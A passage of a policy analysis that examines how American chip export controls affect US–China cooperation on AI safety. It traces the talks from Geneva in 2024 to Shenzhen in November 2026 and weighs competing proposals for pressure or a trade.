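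In June, Anthropic had warned that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a Fudan University research center in Shanghai, noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares days before this call, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. This explains Anthropic's motives as commercial, without relying on a theory about American dominance.

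In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the public asking for the ability to slow frontier AI internationally. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it had 1,224 signatures by the day after its release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A Chinese reply might have offered a cleaner comparison by showing how Beijing reacts to a call for pacing from people who were not running a company, but none seems to have appeared in English. Silence about the letter and anger about the essay would fit the view that Beijing minds the restrictions more than the slowdown, but officials may simply not have thought that a letter from employees deserved an answer.

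### Cooperation without chips

Most of the Chinese critics also asked for joint work on safety. Xiang said that communication and a basic consensus on safety among the major AI powers would become more important as the technology advanced. Liu wanted the two countries to keep competing without treating safety rules as entirely zero-sum, and he said the aim should be "ensuring that humans retain ultimate control". Even the editorial writers argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which suggests they thought the risk was real.

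None of these appeals proposed a threshold, a test or an inspection, so they committed nobody to much. They are compatible with a modest information-exchange program and with wanting the chip controls lifted first.

Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked in comments to NPR "what exactly" cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power. She thought each country wanted to make sure the other could not cut it off from essential technology.

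Some forms of cooperation don't depend on chips. China and the United States could warn each other about incidents or compare methods for testing models, whatever the ratio between their chip supplies. Under agreed pacing, however, China would be promising to hold back its best companies while the United States was already holding them back by other means, and Chinese officials would find it hard to explain what they had received in return.

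Amodei's essay mentions a precedent, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their nuclear missiles. The United States and its allies kept their embargo on advanced technology throughout, so a government can sign an arms agreement with a rival that refuses to sell it computers. But by then the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of missiles and could build as many more as it liked. China has not caught up in chips, and the embargo it faces covers the same chips that a pacing agreement would have to count.

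The American law professor Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal. Such a threat gives China an incentive to agree because Washington can withdraw it. Controls that stay in place whatever China does can't provide that incentive, although they may still slow China down.

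Tone may also be an obstacle. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Falcucci objected that nobody should call China "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" and then expect it to negotiate. He accepted that Amodei might be right about export controls, but would have started from what both countries stood to lose. Beijing has negotiated with people who described it more harshly, so the wording is probably a smaller obstacle than the chips. It may matter more in Washington, where politicians would have to defend a deal with a country that the deal's own supporters had described this way. Amodei did not soften his language afterwards. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position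 on China".

### Trump's opposite objection

President Trump rejected the proposal because he thought it would help China. On 13 September he said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". The next day he called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that nothing else would matter if Beijing took the lead. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

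President Trump thought the plan would end the United States' lead, while the Global Times, a Chinese party newspaper, thought it would make that lead permanent. Trump was responding to the call for American companies to slow down, which would narrow the gap if nothing else changed, whereas the Global Times was mostly responding to the chip restrictions, which would widen it.

The net effect depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can distill American models, copy methods that American companies have proven, read published research or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could do none of this.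 If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, a point the AI Futures Project had made in August.

ChinaTalk looks at two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the American government limits how much computing power companies may use, or how far they may use AI to automate their research. The United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step forward in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, for example, a company that gives up half its computing power falls back by only about 30 percent of one step. In the second, companies keep developing at full speed but spend longer testing finished models before releasing them. If Chinese companies gain six months by following the Americans, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months, the Chinese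 lose about as much as they gain.

These estimates are rough, and the second case isn't really pacing because the companies' internal models would keep improving. But if the estimates are even approximately right, Trump's objection is too strong, and the simple calculation that puts the United States five months behind after a year's delay is too pessimistic, because it assumes that China would keep up its present speed. Amodei would then need a smaller lead for the same delay, which weakens the safety argument for chip restrictions and makes the case for them depend more on the military argument.

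## US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in May 2024. Since then, the two governments have agreed that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons, and have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has publicly offered to limit its computing power. American export controls on chips were in force throughout, so the talks provide some evidence of how such controls affect cooperation.

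### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire complains that the Chinese side used the meeting to protest about chip controls. China's own statement partly supports him, since it mentions a firm objection to American restrictions on Chinese AI. A diplomat led the Chinese team, but the statement also lists officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, contrary to McGuire's suggestion that the team was all diplomats. The White House said it had raised a complaint of its own, about China's misuse of AI.

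The Russian newspaper Kommersant concluded that the Americans had wanted to discuss the risks of using AI, while the Chinese had wanted to discuss an end to the chip restrictions. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three researchers in Shanghai, uses the official Chinese wording and calls the same exchange "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

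The Geneva meeting went ahead even though Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars that day. No second round followed, either in Biden's remaining eight months in office or afterward, although the Fudan researchers date the standstill from the change of American administration in early 2025.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words, which makes it the clearest agreement in the record. It was also easy to make, because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision and the commitment requires no counting or inspection. The US chip controls of 2022 and 2023 were in force when Xi agreed to it, and Washington added another round about two weeks later.

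McGuire calls the nuclear commitment sensible but doubts it can serve as a model. "Nuclear is likely a class of one," he writes. He sees no other military field in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

### Beijing, May 2026

During President Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. According to the news site Domino Theory, China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, but it gave no details of how this would work.

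Bessent doubted that the two countries would be having such discussions if China were ahead. He also told Reuters that the United States would build its own practices and values into AI models and spread them around the world. The Fudan researchers interpret this as an ambition to set global norms, which seems right. These interviews would have reinforced the suspicions of a Chinese official who already saw safety as a cover for American primacy. The protocol was less threatening, since keeping models away from terrorists and criminals does not require either government to restrain its own AI program.

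American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the leaders had discussed chips. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump said the next day that the subject had not come up, and then that it had. He also said China had not approved purchases of the H200 chips that the United States had licensed, because "they want to develop their own".

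### Washington, September 2026

MacCarthy wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (July 2026) that the dialogue might begin just before that month's AI conference in Shanghai. It did not, and relations over AI worsened. Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing a risk of American surveillance, while American officials moved toward barring Chinese models from government systems. Bessent then suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", as Xiao recounts.

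By early September, reporters were asking whether the dialogue was imminent. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two sides remained in communication about AI (邵 and 冯, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in a single sentence at the end that the teams also discussed AI.

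Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials continued to say "AI". On 28 September, Xinhua's Japanese service reported, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to continue the AI dialogue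 with the United States and wanted the UN to have the central role in governing the technology. The name matters little, but the difference is a reason not to treat one government's account of an agreement as proof that the other accepted it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. A country with few chips could pursue these modest aims as easily as one with many.

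Two days later a China Daily editorial supported more dialogue but accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting American chips to Chinese companies abroad, and the rule took effect on the day the presidents met.

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. China's published account of the meeting doesn't mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In that account, Xi calls on the two countries to ensure that "AI is always under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, adds that he also wanted them to work together to prevent security risks from AI.

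Bessent went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear commitment. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control without naming any limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

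The wording also doesn't define human involvement. A general approving a whole operation while software chooses each target might count, and so might a human confirming every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. So far, only the American side has reported the understanding. If Beijing confirmed it, McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are a special case would look weaker.

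| Date | Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans decide on nuclear use | Agreed | Agreed |
| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| May 2026 | A protocol on non-state actors | Announced by Bessent | Not confirmed |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Comparing tests of models before release | Expected by Bessent | General support for dialogue |
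| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military actions | Agreed, according to Bessent | AI under human control, with no military limit named |
| November 2026 | "Moderate regulations" on AI | Both leaders want them, according to Trump | Not confirmed |

### The leading state's refusal

Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching. On the same day, Xi asked for joint work on safety. The leader of the stronger side was publicly rejecting rules, although debates about a compute treaty usually assume that the weaker side will refuse it.

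Trump then softened this position. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At the White House he spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His remarks are not quite contradictory, since a president can reject worldwide regulation and still make a narrow deal with one rival. But they rule out most of what a compute treaty would need, because a cap tight enough to slow AI would cost American companies a lot of money.

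Xi could also ask for human control without offering to give anything up, because he proposed no threshold or inspections. The exchange in Shenzhen shows that Washington may refuse a limit before Beijing has to decide on one, but it does not show that Beijing would have accepted.

### Whether the new dialogue has met

The Geneva talks were the first formal dialogue between the two governments on AI. In 2026 they agreed to another. Whether it has met yet depends on whether the New York exchange of 20 September counts as a session. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News counts it as the first, with He and Bessent as joint chairs. The agreed wording from Washington supports this, because it refers to the "next" exchange in November.

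Other evidence suggests that the new dialogue had not yet held a separate meeting. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department responsible and did not say that the meeting had already happened, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The governments announced the dialogue six days after the New York talks, which were mainly about trade. It seems that two senior officials have discussed AI as part of trade talks, and that nobody has confirmed a separate session.

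United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled the next session for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December, so it may have been held quietly or postponed. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. The Treasury and Commerce Departments were also quarreling openly about chip restrictions, and in her view the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to".

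Other contacts continued. Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China" but insisted on a favorable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

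### Four possible effects of export controls

Chip controls could convince Beijing that Washington is hostile and discourage it from cooperating. They could also give Washington something to trade, push China to do without American chips, or leave China so far behind that it wants limits on American AI. More than one of these may be true, and each leads to a different expectation about the talks.

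If controls mainly signal hostility, talks should go worse after new restrictions. The Shenzhen meeting fits this fairly well. It came three days after the new chip rule and produced no written commitment on AI, and there have been no reports of the session due eight days later. Trump also seemed to worry that restrictions would hurt talks, since he had reportedly put off tougher chip limits. Asked that week about divisions in his administration over pressing Beijing, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) nevertheless describes unusual warmth between the two leaders, and Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader.

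The naval talks in Shanghai also began two days after the rule came out. In July 2024, by contrast, Beijing suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. Anger about chips has therefore not led China to cut off contact, even on military matters. It may have made China less willing to promise anything, but the Nvidia scandal and the quarrel in Trump's cabinet could also explain why so little was agreed.

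Washington has traded export controls for other concessions. In the October 2025 truce, it suspended an extension of its blacklist, and China suspended controls on minerals. No similar exchange for AI safety is known. Washington permitted H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, not for a promise about models or training runs, and in November Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China. The Fudan researchers call the chip issue the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity, but they say China is unlikely to accept conditional approval as a substitute for fair market access. It remains unclear whether China would make concessions in return for better chips or the machines to make them.

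The push toward independence has the most evidence. According to the Fudan researchers, Chinese AI processors made up more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025. Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V4 can now run on Huawei's chips. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably cross "a pretty big red line" for China, although Beijing had shown restraint over the chips themselves. This fits Beijing's preference for making chips rather than buying them.

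Chip independence has not yet changed what China says in the talks. Over time it should weaken American attempts to use chips as a threat or a reward. It might also make a limit easier for China to accept, because with its own chip industry China would have less reason to fear that a treaty would leave it permanently dependent. Both effects could take years, because Chinese chips are, in Bessent's view, "probably many years behind".

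Finally, falling behind might make China want limits on the leader. Xi's call for human control and the Chinese security minister's alarm about American models are both compatible with this. But a government that saw American AI as an urgent danger would be expected to ask the United States to stop training larger models or to cap its computing power, and China has not publicly done so. It has mostly asked for fewer restrictions on itself. The American lead may not yet be large enough to change that, so this effect is still largely untested.

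### Maximum pressure or a trade

McGuire sees three ways to get an effective agreement from Beijing. The first is for Washington to loosen its controls, let China catch up and hope that China keeps its word. The second is to wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Chinese minds. The third, which he considers the only responsible one, is to tighten the controls until the American lead is so wide that Beijing fears it.

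McGuire argues that China is about eight months behind and believes it can catch up, so it will not accept limits that would stop it. China relies on American computing power, which it gets by buying, renting or smuggling chips, or by making its own with American technology. If Washington closed all four routes, the American lead could grow to eighteen or twenty-four months. China would then, he argues, see even modest limits on American AI as in its interest. It would also keep its promises, because it would expect the United States to detect any cheating with its superior models. Until then, McGuire would hold narrow talks about safety and keep export controls off the agenda. He told Politico that this would leave the United States free to develop the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

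The weakest part of this argument is that McGuire explains why a frightened China would want limits on American AI but not why a United States two years ahead would agree to them. He himself says China would have "little leverage". Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggest that a longer lead would make Washington less willing to compromise. "We must stay ahead," he said, and he argued that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defense against Chinese models.

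The earlier calculation about dividing the gains from AI shows the same problem, that a bigger lead gets the United States better terms without making a deal more likely. With an expected American share of 80 percent and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, any American share between 72 and 82 percent suited both governments. If pressure raises the expected share to 95 percent, the acceptable range rises to between 85.5 and 95.5 percent, but it is still ten points wide.

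McGuire could answer that Beijing is too optimistic now and that, by the same calculation, such optimism can leave no deal that suits both sides. If pressure brought Beijing's expectations into line with Washington's, a deal would become possible again. This is the best reason to think his policy could work, but it depends on Chinese leaders concluding that they can't catch up. Tong Zhao's account of their nuclear policy suggests they might instead conclude that they have to build faster.

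Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the same think tank as McGuire, would consider loosening the controls in return for an AI safety pact. According to Domino Theory, he told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression". He said they had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so the United States should not treat them as non-negotiable.

If the controls have achieved as little as Mallaby thinks, however, China may not concede much to have them lifted. Mallaby could reply that they still raise costs for Chinese companies and limit how many customers they can serve, even if they have not stopped those companies from building strong models. Lifting the controls would then be worth something to Beijing and do little harm to American security. McGuire would dispute that the harm is small, because he expects China to use additional computing power for cyberattacks and military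 operations.

The order of the exchange would also matter, because the United States couldn't take back chips it had delivered if China later stopped honoring a safety promise. A trade would be safer in stages, with Washington licensing a limited number of chips each year and renewing the licenses only if inspectors reported that China had complied. But Washington had allowed, forbidden and again allowed sales of the H20 within a few months, so Chinese officials would want some assurance that the next president or Congress would keep the bargain, and Democrats had just won both chambers.

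Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, objects to pressure for a different reason. In a reply to Anthropic's case for tighter controls, he argues that portraying Chinese progress as the result of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical talks on safety harder. His objection is partly about language, so it would apply even if the controls didn't change.

### Chinese accounts, and what each side predicted

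In September, Xiao advised the two governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The Commerce Department then issued its rule eleven days before the session planned for 27 November. Xiao is more concerned about confidence than about chips, and she does not ask Washington to lift its controls first. She also criticizes Beijing, which she thinks let the United States choose most of the subjects by not setting out a clear agenda of its own.

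She would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists. The governments could, for example, name critical infrastructure that AI-enabled cyberattacks must not touch. She also proposes emergency contacts and shared testing methods. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, similarly suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. MacCarthy wants a neutral technical body to set testing standards for both American and Chinese models. None of these proposals would change the ratio of computing power between the two countries, and a common test would restrain both countries' companies without requiring either country to accept a lower rank.

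The Fudan researchers expected gradual, technical consultations about chips instead of a general relaxation of controls. They were right that controls would not be relaxed, but by November Washington had tightened its rules again. They see both American policies, selling older chips and withholding newer ones, as ways to preserve a lead.

| Source | What it expects | Record to early December 2026 |
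|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Real limits only after the American lead grows | No real limits; the lead has not grown as he proposes |
| Mallaby | Controls could buy a safety pact | No known offer |
| Xiao | New restrictions before talks damage them | A new rule, then no published account of the planned session |
| Fudan University | Phased consultations on chips | New restrictions |

China agreed to the nuclear commitment in 2024 and the incident channel in 2026 while American controls were still in place. This counts against the crudest form of the American argument that China will not cooperate on AI until Washington lifts those controls. It also counts against the crudest form of the other American argument, that China will agree to nothing without much greater pressure, since the American lead was still only some months long. By September 2026, Washington had also eased one control by allowing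 H200 sales.

This evidence is consistent with both McGuire's and Mallaby's views, because neither takes the most simplistic position. McGuire accepts that China will sign narrow agreements and doubts only that it will accept constraints on its development. Mallaby is discussing a pact that nobody has negotiated. The nuclear commitment and the incident channel require neither country to give up any chips, so they don't show what China would want in return for a limit on computing power.

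Anna Sytnik of St Petersburg State University told Kommersant in May that any agreement would probably be soft and mostly technical, with emergency channels and exchanges of risk assessments. She thought controls on computing clusters, chip supplies or the size of training runs were much less realistic. She said Washington might see such measures as a limit on its own leadership, while Beijing might see them as an attempt to lock in the American advantage under the guise of safety. Six months later the talks had produced an incident channel, but neither government had made a proposal on compute.
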